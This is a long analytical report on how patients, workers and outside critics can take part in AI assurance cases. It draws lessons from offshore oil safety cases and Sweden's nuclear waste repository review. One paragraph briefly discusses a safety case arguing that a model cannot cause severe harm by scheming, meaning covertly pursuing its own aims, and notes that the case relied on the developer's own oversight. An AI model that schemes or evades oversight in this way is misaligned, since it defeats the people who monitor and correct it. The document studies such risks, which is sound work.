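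*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes affected people among the roles in its prototype, which is for outside professionals who assess both how an organisation built a system and how the system performs. The six roles are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and "impacted communities", which include advocates and representatives. The assessor interviews people in each role, grades the organisation's practices and writes a report. A responsibility matrix, with a row for each role and a column for each stage of the system's life, is meant to show who is responsible for what.

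Kim and colleagues published the matrix as an outline without assigning the responsibilities, because these may differ between systems. That is reasonable, but an organisation could leave the row for impacted communities nearly empty and still have a completed matrix. The interview questions are also more detailed for leaders, who are asked about purpose, data and deployment. Impacted communities get two main questions, on how the model might affect them and what part they play in assessing its impact, and an optional one on how they can give input. Kim and colleagues kept these questions general because community members may know less about the model.

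They tried the prototype on two real systems:

| | Document tagging | Housing allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Large private firm | Large public agency |
| Purpose | Label business documents for later processing | Improve how the agency allocates housing assistance |
| Status | Already withdrawn | In testing and validation |
| People interviewed | 4 employees: a leader, a designer, a developer and a developer who was also a deployer | 7 people: a leader, 3 who combined design, development and deployment, and 3 end-users |
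| People from impacted communities | None | None |

The omission matters more in the housing case, where the people who need homes bear the consequences. One of the agency's end-users doubted that people seeking housing would understand the interview questions. That may be true, but it is a reason to rewrite the questions and doesn't show what those people could contribute. The same end-user wanted concrete information on the model's effects but had no way to get it, and people waiting for housing might have supplied some.

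Kim and colleagues also asked six assurance and governance specialists about the prototype, and most considered it comprehensive. They found these specialists through their own professional networks, industry organisations and referrals. Three came from large financial companies, two from a car manufacturer and one from a non-profit. Their approval is useful evidence that professionals could apply the method, but weak evidence that it works for affected people. Kim and colleagues list interviews with impacted communities as future work.

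Lists based on a system's effects can also leave out the people who supplied its data and labour. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. In their terms, a parent scored by a child-welfare tool is a primary stakeholder, while someone whose online writing trains a language model is a secondary one. They interviewed twelve people and described three types: reluctant data contributors, unsupported activists and well-intentioned practitioners.

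Ajmani and colleagues adapt Arnstein's ladder into three rungs: being informed, consenting, and having agency, which means having some power over the outcome. Each rung depends on the one below. One interviewee, a volunteer moderator, knew that companies were training language models on her community's content, but could refuse only by leaving. Another had accepted paid work as a content moderator after seeing sample material, and then had to watch gruesome videos from the war in her home country. She did not know that her work was also training an AI system. By contrast, a clinician who labelled mental health data could decline a distressing session and receive a different one.

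Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, and chose three people from each of four roles. Their interviews show that these problems exist, but not how common they are. For the hospital, the interviews suggest adding a question to the search about whose records and work went into the model. Those people might be patients at another hospital or contractors who labelled the data. Nobody could invite every person whose posts trained a large model, but a union or a group of former data workers could examine a claim that the developer obtained its data fairly.

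### What is open at each stage

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes three versions of a safety case, following a British defence standard for software. The preliminary case comes after the team has defined and reviewed the requirements. The interim case follows the initial design and early checks, and the operational case comes just before use. For the hospital tool, they would offer participants roughly the following:

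| Version | Still open | What participants can examine | Cost of changing course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Most of the design, the harms to cover and the evidence to collect | An outline of the argument and a first list of hazards, but no test results | Low: mainly rewriting plans |
| Interim | Alert thresholds, screens, staffing and further tests | A prototype and early results | Moderate: new data, retraining or redesign |
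| Operational | Whether and where to launch, limits on use, and monitoring | The working tool and the full evidence | High: a delayed launch, retrained staff and perhaps a broken contract |

Even the preliminary case comes too late to influence whether a tool is built, because the hospital has already written requirements for it by then. Participants who are meant to influence that decision have to meet before anyone drafts the requirements.

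Kelly reports an expensive example of leaving the safety argument too late. At the Sellafield nuclear site, designers of the Alpha Reduction Plant worked more or less independently of the people preparing its safety case. When the safety department received a firm proposal, it found serious hazards and the designers had to start again. They repeated the mistake, and the next proposal had different serious problems. They reached an acceptable design only on the third redesign, when they included the safety case in the design requirements. This is a single engineering case with no public participation, but it shows how an objection takes more work to address later in the design process, whoever raises it.

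In a smaller example from AI, the firm behind the document-tagging pilot decided what the tool was for without adequately consulting the employees who were meant to use it. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it. Kim and colleagues argue that an assessment at the start would have made the failure cheaper.

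Involving people late also causes problems because people forget or leave. In the housing pilot, three successive teams had worked on the model, and one end-user struggled to answer questions about work done long before. Kelly warns that a team that writes its safety argument at the end may lose the reasons for its design decisions. Participants' reasons can be lost in the same way. If patients reject a proposed alert threshold, the team should record why at the time, so that a new manager does not reintroduce it months later.

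### Little to examine, or little to change

The later people join, the more they can examine but the less they can change. ECNL began working with Discord while the company was still developing ideas. It reports that this let it influence several product areas, but also that there was less concrete information to share and less direction for the discussion. ECNL was a partner in the work, so this is not an independent evaluation. According to Partnership on AI, companies often do user research after they have largely designed or already released a product, when people may be unable to secure substantive changes.

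People who take part early need something to examine before the model is finished. The hospital could show them how nurses rank patients now, including their mistakes, and ask them to work through a few invented cases. It could also show them an outline of the argument. Kelly's example of a preliminary argument claims that a car's braking system is safe in "normal operation", a phrase its authors must still define. Patients could ask what counts as normal operation in an emergency department, and whether it includes a winter night with half the usual staff.

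The outline can also show who decides. *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, by Kelly, Bate and colleagues, concerns a computer platform for controlling aircraft engines. Its diagram attaches a stakeholder symbol to the top claim, that the platform is acceptably safe, to show that the customer ultimately decides what is acceptable. The diagram does not include airline passengers. A hospital could attach a symbol for its patient panel to the claim about fairness in the same way, so that everyone knows from the start who must agree to the claim.

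Repeated involvement eases the dilemma because participants can set conditions early and check them later. At the preliminary stage, patients might say that the tool must not miss deterioration more often in patients who need an interpreter than in other patients. At the interim stage, they would check that the planned tests measure this, and before launch they would look at the results. By then, the hospital will have spent most of the money and have strong reasons to explain away a failure. Repeated involvement alone does not reduce that pressure, so the hospital should also agree in advance what happens if the tool fails.

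Returning participants understand the project better, but they may also grow attached to it. A panel that has spent a year improving a tool may find it hard to recommend abandoning it. Adding some new members before launch would help, though the project team would have to explain the system again. ECNL and SocietyInside also caution against overburdening people who take part repeatedly.

Kim and colleagues recommend assessment after every stage where possible, and suggest that an early assessment may be the most valuable when resources are scarce. They support this with two retrospective pilots. However, participants in an early meeting cannot observe how nurses behave once the scores appear on their screens. A hospital that has money for only two rounds of participation would do better to hold one before it decides to build the tool and another before launch, while it can still decide not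 to use it.

A hospital can also launch the tool in stages. Before the Sizewell B nuclear power station opened in Britain, its operators presented separate safety cases for loading fuel, generating power and supplying the national grid. The hospital could likewise run the tool without showing staff its scores, then use it on one ward, and later extend it to the whole building. Participants could examine real results from each stage before the hospital moved to the next.

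### Return points after deployment

An assurance case can become wrong after launch even if it was right on the day. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid point out that new regulations, new safety evidence and design changes can all challenge a safety case while a system is in use. For an AI tool, complaints and incidents supply new evidence, and a model update changes the design. Each should bring participants back to a particular part of the argument:

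- After a complaint, the hospital checks whether the case already covers the harm. If it does not, or if several complaints follow the same pattern, the panel helps decide whether to add a claim or restrict the tool.
- After a serious incident, the hospital suspends the affected use if necessary. It then asks the patients or relatives concerned, if they are willing, which assumption failed. The existing panel may have no experience of that harm.
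- Before a model update, the hospital checks which evidence still applies, since test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. A change to the scores or the alert threshold should go to the panel, while a corrected spelling mistake need not.

The hospital should treat a move to a new ward or a different group of patients like an update, even if the software stays the same. Before launch, it should also write into the case which changes will trigger a discussion. Otherwise the people who want to install an update will decide whether it is important enough to discuss.

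Complaints are an unreliable way to find problems, because the people with the least power to complain make the fewest complaints. For example, a patient who doesn't know that software ranked her cannot object to her rank. Partnership on AI describes community panels that help organisations understand emerging problems after release. Such a panel could meet on fixed dates as well as after incidents. At each meeting, it could examine a sample of cases from the groups that the hospital identified as least able to complain, including patients who went home without anyone reporting a problem.

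## Giving participants standing, time and money

A patient panel that meets regularly can still fail if the hospital chooses which documents it sees, sends them the night before and pays only for its own experts. Two older safety regimes gave participants standing, a right to take part that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. In Australia, offshore oil and gas operators must show a regulator that they involved their workers in the safety case. In Sweden, environmental groups could challenge a nuclear waste repository's safety analysis in court, and for 19 years they received public funding to do so. Neither regime involves AI, so they are only suggestive evidence of what such rights would do for an AI assurance case.

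### Offshore workers and the safety case

The offshore safety case grew out of the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in July 1988, which killed 167 people. Workers on the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case for each installation to a regulator. He also held that the whole workforce needed to be involved for operations to be safe. Britain adopted safety cases offshore, and Australia later did the same. A safety case may describe a sound procedure for handing over maintenance work, but the people on shift know whether anyone follows it.

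*Involving the workforce* (2025), by Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, explains Regulation 2.11, the country's rule on involving workers in safety cases. The operator must demonstrate, to the regulator's reasonable satisfaction, that it effectively consulted workers, including contractors' staff, and that they participated when it developed or revised the safety case. It must support this with adequate documents, which could include records identifying the workers who took part. The safety case must also provide for continuing consultation, so that workers can form their own informed opinions about the dangers they face.

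Unlike an organisation under the GDPR, an Australian operator cannot decide that consultation is inappropriate. It also carries the burden of proof, so workers do not have to show that the consultation was inadequate.

NOPSEMA's November 2025 guidance describes effective involvement. Most of it is worded as good practice ("should") rather than as a legal requirement ("must").

1. Workers receive the relevant information before anyone makes the decision. This may include hazard reports, risk assessments and injury data, in a form that suits their language, literacy and numeracy.
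2. They get enough time to respond, including time during working hours. Their health and safety representatives also get time to talk to the people they represent.
3. Managers consider the workers' views before deciding. They may reject a suggestion, but they should be able to document what they considered and why they accepted or rejected it.
4. The operator promptly tells workers the outcome.
5. If the two sides can't agree, they follow a set procedure for settling disagreements, including disagreements about the consultation itself.

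On the fourth step, the guidance says only that giving reasons for rejecting a suggestion "may be beneficial". The operator also remains responsible for the safety case. Workers therefore have a right to advise, but no share in the decision and no veto. According to NOPSEMA, they usually contribute most to identifying hazards and less to assessing risks and choosing controls. This uses their knowledge well, but it leaves the operator to propose how much risk is acceptable.

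According to the guidance, hazard workshops often work better away from the facility, where daily tasks don't interrupt them, but workers can judge a new procedure better on site. Senior managers who visit should talk to workers without the facility's own managers present, since people may not raise a problem in front of their supervisor. Health and safety representatives must take accredited training.

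An operator may have to write the safety case for a new facility before it has hired most of the workforce. NOPSEMA still expects the operator to consult as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator can ask workers at similar facilities, any staff it has already hired, and contractors that usually employ people for such work. It should tell the regulator what it tried, what it learned and what it will do once more workers arrive. A hospital planning its first triage tool could similarly consult patients and nurses at a hospital that already has one, then review the argument with its own patients before launch.

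### What workers and the industry report

A legal duty does not guarantee meaningful involvement. Companies have generally taken involvement to mean that workers review the safety case before it goes to the regulator. The British trade body Offshore Energies UK concedes in *Safety Case Workforce Involvement* that such reviews "can often be superficial", with few workers taking part. By that stage, the safety case's authors have already chosen the hazards and controls.

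Australian unions had similar complaints. For ACTU's *Offshore Resources Safety Review* (2019), the country's trade union confederation surveyed 381 offshore workers:

| Experience | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Never consulted on a safety case before a facility began operating | 74% |
| Never consulted on changes to a safety case during operations | 69% |
| Not told about the safety case for their latest facility before starting work there | 26% |
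| Had suggested a change to a safety case | 23% |
| Said the operator listened, among those who had suggested a change | 53% |

Several workers had never seen the safety case or did not know where to find it. Others said it was "too big" or that workers were too busy to understand it.

Some of these figures may have an innocent explanation. Most respondents had operational jobs, and an operator may hire for these jobs after writing the first version. Workers may also not know that the operator consulted their representatives. The low rate of consultation on later changes is harder to explain by timing. But the unions were campaigning for stronger rights when they ran the survey, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the problem was across the industry.

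ACTU wanted operators to consult unions on the first version of a safety case and to go through the case with each new workforce. It also wanted health and safety representatives to be able to trigger a review, as they already could at hazardous sites on land. Offshore, only the operator or the regulator could start a revision. A Senate inquiry had made similar recommendations in 2018. Australia has since replaced its offshore safety regulations, but Regulation 2.11 still refers to workers who are "identifiable before the safety case is developed". ACTU had criticised this wording for leaving out people hired later.

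None of these British and Australian documents measures whether involving workers in safety cases reduced accidents. NOPSEMA states that research has linked workers' participation to fewer injuries, but cites no study. The evidence on compliance is better. A regulator can make every operator keep records of consultation, yet many workers may still not remember being consulted.

### Paying the critics of Sweden's repository

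NOPSEMA's guidance offers workers time, information and training, but not money to hire their own experts. Swedish environmental groups had such money and used it to examine the plans of SKB, which is owned by the country's nuclear power companies and is responsible for disposing of their waste. In March 2011 SKB applied to bury about 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. The fuel would lie in 6,000 copper canisters, each surrounded by clay, about 470 metres down in the bedrock. SKB's main safety report ran to about 900 pages and covered the million years after the repository closes.

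The groups worked through MKG, an office they set up in 2004. Its members included the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and Friends of the Earth Sweden. According to MKG (2023), it first received money from the Nuclear Waste Fund for 2005 and used the money to run an office with two or three employees. The nuclear companies pay fees into the fund, and a state agency decides on payments out of it. The industry therefore helped pay for criticism of its own plans, but SKB could not stop the payments when it disliked the criticism. MKG also had six years to build its knowledge before SKB applied.

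MKG's *Decision-making process* describes two parallel reviews of the application. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority examined it under the Nuclear Activities Act, and a land and environment court examined it under the Environmental Code. Both then advised the government, which made the decision. Public agencies, municipalities, academics and civil society organisations could submit evidence and objections to both reviews. The host municipality could normally also block the project, because the government needed its consent.

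### The copper objection

The canister, the repository's most important barrier, has a five-centimetre copper shell around a cast-iron insert. SKB's safety analysis relied on the copper corroding extremely slowly once the oxygen in the sealed repository had run out. MKG and several corrosion researchers doubted that it would corrode so slowly.

MKG's *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion* describes part of the dispute. In an 18-year field experiment called FEBEX, pits formed relatively quickly in copper buried in clay. SKB attributed this to an oxygen leak. MKG replied that such experiments run out of oxygen within weeks or months, so a leak could not explain the damage. MKG also wanted SKB to dig up copper that had been heated for 18 years in another experiment, at SKB's underground laboratory. A package from that experiment had shown unexpectedly high corrosion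 after only five years, but SKB refused to retrieve another.

This is one party's account of a scientific dispute, but it shows what a small paid staff can do over many years. MKG identified an assumption in the safety analysis, found test results that seemed to contradict it, answered the company's explanation and proposed a further test. Residents who first saw the 900 pages at a public meeting could hardly have done the same.

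The court held hearings in 2017, some in the two municipalities where SKB wanted to build. Nacka District Court's *Statement of the Land and Environment Court* (2018) explains how the court weighed the evidence. The court listed the uncertainties that appeared anywhere in the case, including in the opposing parties' submissions and testimony. It then removed those that SKB had already allowed for in its safety analysis. Finally, it asked whether the remaining uncertainties were together large enough to matter for the regulator's risk limit.

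On 23 January 2018 the court approved most of the application, including the site, the bedrock, the clay and the environmental impact assessment. The canister was the exception. The court found significant uncertainty about five matters:

- general corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- cracking caused by sulphide in metal under stress
- hydrogen making the metal brittle
- the effect of radiation on the last three processes

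SKB's analysis put the risk well below the limit, and the court accepted that some uncertainty was unavoidable over such long periods. But the court still could not conclude that the repository would stay within the limit. It advised that the project was permissible only if SKB supplied evidence that the canister would be safe in the long term.

### The case for approval

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recommended approval on the same day. It considered that SKB had the potential to meet the safety requirements, and it could demand more evidence before excavation and again before operation. According to the authority's *International peer review of repository application*, ten specialists chosen by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency had also found the application well substantiated on the whole in 2012, although they suggested areas for further work.

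In SKB's *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process*, its managing director conceded that the company had not fully answered the court's questions about the canister. She pointed to the later licensing stages, for which SKB was already preparing more detailed answers.

The court and the regulator disagreed largely about when the evidence had to be ready. The court held that the Environmental Code required proof before the government's decision, so the court could not consider research that SKB promised to do afterwards. The regulator applied a different law, which allows approval in steps, so each could have been right under the law it applied.

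The court found only that SKB had not ruled out the copper canisters failing. It gave a conditional yes, although MKG summarised the opinion as a "no". Some of the court's judges have technical training, but in *Delbetänkandet Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2025), its comments on a later reform proposal, the court explained that it examines radiation safety only in general terms and leaves the details to the regulator. However, MKG reports that the regulator's main corrosion expert did not want to approve the application at that stage, so the regulator's specialists may have been less united than its recommendation suggested.

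### From the court's doubts to the building site

SKB sent the government more information on copper in April 2019. According to MKG's *News and events*, the company maintained that corrosion was not a problem and that the court lacked the competence to judge it. The government asked other parties to comment, and the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, Friends of the Earth Sweden and MKG sent a reply. The groups could therefore answer the new evidence as well as the original application.

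The government approved the repository on 27 January 2022, according to the Nacka court's 2024 summary of the case. The environmental groups asked for a judicial review, but the Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision in May 2023, MKG reports. The government's approval bound the Nacka court, which issued the environmental permit in October 2024. A higher court then refused leave to appeal.

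SKB broke ground in January 2025. In June 2026 the municipality's status report, *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026), described tree felling and other preparatory work above ground. SKB still needed the regulator to approve a preliminary safety report before it could start excavating rock. It expected the repository to be ready for waste about ten years after that approval. Finland, which also plans to use copper canisters, is further ahead. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the Finnish repository received an operating licence in October, the first in the world for used fuel. Another country has therefore accepted the approach, but nobody can yet observe how the canisters last over thousands of years.

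The objection helped bring the canister's weaknesses before a court, though it did not stop the Swedish project or change the site. The court's opinion led SKB to submit more evidence, which its critics could then challenge. It is unclear how much of this was due to the environmental groups, because the court did not state in its summary whose evidence had persuaded it. Separately, the host municipality refused to take ultimate responsibility for the sealed repository. The court asked for this to be settled, and Swedish law now makes the state solely responsible for any clean-up after final closure.

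MKG's funding ended before the regulator received the preliminary safety report. A new government came to power in 2022 and provided no money for 2024, so MKG closed its office at the end of 2023 and continued with volunteers. By MKG's account, only the nuclear industry had opposed further funding. The fund still held 82.9 billion kronor at the end of 2024, according to the Swedish National Debt Office's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed*, although most of that has to pay for disposal. The regulator had argued that the remaining copper questions could wait for later stages, but the groups that had pressed those questions no longer had paid staff when the next stage began.

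Sweden has since changed its licensing rules for nuclear facilities. The government's bill, *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026), proposed that environmental organisations could appeal against licences under the Nuclear Activities Act. It also proposed an optional early approval by the government, which would replace the kind of review in which the court gave its 2018 opinion. Parliament passed laws based on the bill, including *Lag om ändring i strålskyddslagen* (2026), with effect from 17 June 2026. A right to appeal is useful, but an organisation without staff may struggle to use it in a technical case.

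### What an AI project can borrow

The hospital with the triage tool could give its patient panel standing through a written agreement, with the right to see the assurance case and its evidence, record objections and receive an answer before launch. The hospital could give the same rights to a few patient organisations, which are likely to outlast any group of volunteers.

The hospital could also pay panel members for their time and let them choose their own statistician. Someone outside the project team, such as a local charity, should hold the money, and the hospital should commit enough to last until well after launch. Otherwise the money may run out just as the first real results arrive, much as MKG's did. A small hospital may find this expensive for a single tool, but several hospitals could share the cost of an adviser.

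A neutral forum is harder to arrange. The hospital and the panel could agree on an outside chair, with one clinical and one technical member, to judge whether the hospital has answered an objection. It could follow the Swedish court's method. Suppose the hospital's tests show that the tool misses 4 per cent of patients who are getting worse, and the agreed limit is 6 per cent. The panel objects that the tests left out patients who need an interpreter. If those patients are a tenth of all who get worse, and the tool misses 30 per cent of them, the overall rate rises to 6.6 per cent, which is over the limit. If they are only a hundredth, the overall rate stays below 4.3 per cent. The objection would then not refute the claim about the overall rate, but it would seriously weaken any claim that the tool is fair.

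The hospital should have to answer objections, as an Australian operator does. It would record the options it considered, its decision and its reasons for each one. It would also have to give the panel those reasons, a step NOPSEMA only suggests. If the hospital cannot answer an objection before launch, it must decide whether the answer can wait. Waiting is reasonable if the harm would show up quickly and the hospital could limit it by switching the tool off, as in a short trial on one ward where nurses check every patient. It is much less reasonable if nobody would notice the harm. A canister corroding deep underground is an extreme case, but a hospital may also never learn that a patient it sent home got worse.

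Other features of the two regimes do not carry over to hospital AI. An offshore operator can list its platform's workers, who may spend years learning how the platform behaves, but a hospital does not know who next year's patients will be, and most will see the tool's effects only once, if at all. Colleagues select health and safety representatives and can tell them about problems, whereas a patient panel has to build such links through wards and community organisations. Forsmark's bedrock will be much the same in ten years, but an AI supplier may sell one model to fifty hospitals and update it every month.

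Most AI developers also have no regulator like NOPSEMA, which can ask an operator to prove that it involved its workers. A buyer can partly fill this gap. The hospital's contract could require access to the test results and make the supplier's final payment depend on written answers to the panel's objections. This would not help if the hospital itself wanted to ignore the panel, so a health authority that funds several hospitals would be a better enforcer.

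Sweden's review took almost seven years to reach the court's opinion and more than thirteen to reach a permit. An AI supplier may replace its model several times a year, and a hospital can't wait each time for a new office to hire staff and learn the subject. The panel, its adviser and the forum therefore need to exist before the next tool arrives. They could then spend a few weeks on what has changed, if the supplier sends them the new test results before the update goes live.

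## Making the argument open to outside inspection

The patient panel and its statistician could read the hospital's assurance case under their written agreement. Most of the 40,000 patients the tool scores each year will never meet the panel or the statistician, so they depend on what the hospital publishes and on whether they can understand it. The same applies to any journalist, regulator or judge who takes an interest later.

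### What participation could add to oversight

If a hospital publishes only an error rate, readers have to guess why it considers that rate acceptable. An assurance case also gives the reasons, and writers who must explain them to patients have to make them readable. Sophie Arana of the Alan Turing Institute argues in the 2024 blog post *More than a checklist exercise* that structured, accessible arguments let stakeholders review a case and flag problems, though she does not test this claim there.

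Some evidence suggests that specialists can use a published argument in this way. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fictional robotics company could rely on that case when it used the model to write code. They found that the main claim covered only use inside Google and so assumed Google's own oversight. They also interpreted the case's threshold for severe harm as more than $1 billion, a hundred times the $10 million limit they had set for the company. Test scores alone would not have revealed either problem. But these readers included safety engineers, and nobody who would work beside the robots took part.

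Participants' questions could also force hidden assumptions into writing. If a patient asks what happens at night when no interpreter is on duty, the hospital must either write down an answer or leave a visible gap. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York list "making the implicit explicit" among the benefits of their assurance software, though they are describing their own product. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) is the closest example, a case study of a project called ASPEN in which the developer, operator, user and owner of a service reviewed one another's claims in a shared diagram and settled disputes in meetings. It shows that the process can work among people who each have a recognised role in the service, but not whether outsiders would get answers to their questions.

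Finally, a published answer to each objection shows a regulator or court what the hospital knew and when. ASPEN's web tool automatically saved every element of the diagram with its author and earlier versions. In Sweden, the court could weigh the copper objection partly because the critics' evidence and the company's replies were on the record. For AI assurance cases, this benefit has been argued for but not demonstrated. Burr and Leslie suggest that people could use legal mechanisms against an organisation whose published argument proves unconvincing, but they give no example. Publication could also make the record worse, because a hospital that fears lawsuits may write shorter and vaguer answers. An agreement that requires reasons for each answer would limit this.

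### Active checking and the burden on readers

Burr and Leslie take the idea of active checking from O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. Suppose the hospital states that nurses can overrule the tool. A patient's daughter who reads this could simply decide whether to believe it, or she could check it actively by asking how often nurses overruled the tool last month and comparing the answer with what she saw on the ward. To check it, she needs access to the figure, enough knowledge to interpret it and someone who has to reply.

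Burr and Leslie acknowledge that intellectual property rights and a lack of technical knowledge often hinder such checking. They also take seriously Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's 2018 criticism of transparency as an ideal for algorithms. Disclosure can hide information, as when a company hands over a huge number of documents just before a court case. It can also leave members of the public to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. Ananny and Crawford also doubted that transparency reliably produces trust, because little research had confirmed that it does. Burr and Leslie add that automated reporting could make the problem worse by producing large volumes of documents that even the developers have not thought about.

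They reply that an argument's weak points are more likely to show when it is open to criticism. This addresses the problem of vagueness well, but only partly addresses the problem of length. The structure of a case helps, because a deaf patient can go straight to the claim about communication and read only the evidence beneath it. However, SKB's safety report also contained an argument, and a paid office took years to examine its 900 pages.

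Readers therefore need help checking what is published. If ten patient groups each spend 30 hours checking the same test results, they use 300 hours of mostly unpaid time. A paid statistician could do the work once and publish the findings for all of them. The hospital should also name a member of staff who must answer readers' questions by a fixed date.

### A simpler notation than GSN

Burr and Leslie made their diagrams simpler than Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) so that more people could take part. GSN has separate elements for strategies, contexts, assumptions and justifications, whereas an ethical assurance case consists mainly of goals, claims, warrants and evidence. Burr and Leslie accept that their format can express much less than GSN.

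One thing readers lose is the strategy, which explains how the smaller claims are meant to support the main one. Suppose the strategy in a GSN diagram is to address every identified hazard, and a list of twelve hazards is attached. If only eleven claims follow, a careful reader can see that one is missing. Without the strategy and the list, the reader couldn't tell from the diagram that a claim was missing.

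Assumptions are also easier to miss in the simpler format. GSN gives them their own symbol, so a reader can scan the page for them. Without that symbol, the assumption that new patients resemble those in the test data might appear in a warrant or a description, or be left out. Patients are well placed to question that assumption, so a simplified diagram should have a list of assumptions printed beside it.

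Burr and Leslie also left open whether their format would follow the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, an industry standard for representing assurance cases. Following it could help software trace which claims depend on which evidence. The hospital could keep a detailed GSN version for the panel's statistician and a simple one for everyone else, with each claim numbered the same in both. Someone would have to update both versions whenever the model changed, or the public would be reading an argument the hospital no longer relied on.

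### Publishing cases on the Turing Institute's platform

The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, free software from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, lets a team build its case as a diagram. According to the Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, collaborators can comment on individual elements, for example to raise a concern about evidence. The case's authors control who may view, comment on or edit it. The Discover section lets users browse public cases and argument patterns, which stakeholders could also help to write.

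Attaching a comment to a claim is more useful than sending an email, because other readers can see the objection beside the claim. But the authors decide whether outsiders can see the case, and the Alan Turing Institute describes no duty to answer comments. An organisation can also run its own copy of the software. This suits a hospital with confidential evidence, but the public can't inspect a case on a private copy unless the hospital publishes it elsewhere.

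In its description, the institute does not say how many cases are public or how many of those concern systems in use. The platform therefore shows that publishing a case is technically easy, but not that organisations do it. A useful count would leave out teaching examples and templates, then record how many of the remaining cases have comments from outsiders and how many changed as a result.

### Whether untrained readers understand the diagrams

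Supporters of diagrams often claim that they are easier to understand. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) reports that the main benefit companies have experienced from GSN diagrams is better comprehension among project stakeholders. This evidence comes from industry experience, and a company's project stakeholders may have little in common with patients. Many companies still use ordinary text. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) explains that developers can write text without learning a notation, although unstructured text can be harder to verify.

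Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether people without technical training understand an assurance case better as a diagram or as text. In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), Holloway, a NASA researcher who preferred words to diagrams, observed that apparently nobody had done any experiment comparing notations for safety cases, probably because a fair test was so hard to design. Holloway rewrote a small GSN argument in five ways: ordinary prose, structured prose, an indented outline, a two-column proof and a format based on the programming language LISP.

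Structured prose looks most promising for patients. It uses full sentences but always labels the claim, the evidence and the reason for relying on that evidence. The hospital could write: "The evidence that the tool is fair is a set of test results for each group of patients. The justification for using this evidence is that patients and staff chose the fairness measure together." A reader can dispute the second sentence without learning any symbols.

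The nearest experiments compare descriptions of business processes. In *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions*, Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues (2012) tested 196 participants at universities in the Netherlands, Germany and Australia, some with formal training in describing processes and some without. Participants read about processes such as planning a project, either as flowcharts in a standard notation or as numbered written steps. The written steps significantly improved understanding in both groups, but the flowcharts did so only among trained readers. Neither format was significantly better overall, and using both often gave better results.

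However, *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models* (Haisjackl and Zugal, 2015) found that text did worse than diagrams for a different kind of process description. Readers of the text made more errors, took longer and reported more mental effort, because they had to combine separate pieces of text mentally. Readers of a long assurance case may face the same difficulty when several claims depend on one test. Neither experiment transfers directly to assurance cases, which give reasons to believe something rather than describe a process. Together they are a modest reason to offer both text and a diagram, rather than a diagram alone.

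If the hospital uses symbols, patients could help design them. Caire, Genon and colleagues cite evidence that business stakeholders have a very poor understanding of the notations used to specify software requirements. In five related studies, they found that novices designed more understandable symbols than experts did.

The hospital could run its own small test before it publishes. It could randomly assign 60 patients and relatives to read the argument as a diagram or as structured prose, 30 to each, with the same piece of evidence removed from both. It would tell them that the argument might be incomplete, then ask what the hospital claims, why it believes the claim and what is missing. Groups this small would reveal only a large difference, but they would be enough to identify a format that hardly anyone can follow.

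Holloway asks whether it is worse for a sound argument to fail to convince people or for an unsound one to succeed. For a tool that could send a very ill patient home, it is worse for an unsound argument to succeed. The hospital should therefore count how many readers accept the faulty argument and give less weight to how many call it clear.

### Testing the people who approve the system

In a proposal published in August 2026, Barrett and colleagues suggest testing the people who decide whether to deploy an AI system. They are concerned that time pressure reduces scrutiny, and that AI-written documents can look coherent when nobody really understands them. The decision-maker would write a personal statement claiming to understand enough to make the decision. It would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be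 making. For each subject, the decision-maker must demonstrate five abilities. The table pairs tests from the proposal with versions that might suit a patient panel.

| Ability | Test for the decision-maker | Possible question for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the argument without notes to a newcomer, who must then be able to restate it | In your own words, why does the hospital think the tool is safe? |
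| Reason | Reconstruct why an important claim follows from its support | Which claim matters most to you, and what supports it? |
| Predict | Write down how a change would affect the argument before seeing the expert's answer | Which claims would you doubt if interpreters stopped working at night? |
| Challenge | Find an error that an expert has planted | This version has a gap. Can you find it? |
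| Revise | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation | What result would make you want the tool switched off? |

The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and says whether the decision depends on it. They may rely on someone else's expertise but must explain why that reliance is justified.

A team of four developed the tests over 12 weeks for the invented robotics company. The team has not yet taken the tests, so nobody knows whether they measure understanding well or lead to better decisions. Writing the statements did make team members admit gaps in their understanding of the case, even though they had worked on it.

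The patient versions of the tests should assess the document rather than the patients. A pass mark for patients would exclude people whose experience the hospital needs and give the hospital an excuse to ignore awkward objections. If eight of the twelve panel members cannot explain why the hospital trusts the tool's alerts, the hospital should rewrite the explanation. The rule on relying on others also suits a panel, because its members can leave the error rates to their statistician and say why they trust that person. Some of the proposed tests would not suit patients, such as working out how much confidence in each claim should fall when a measurement proves unreliable.

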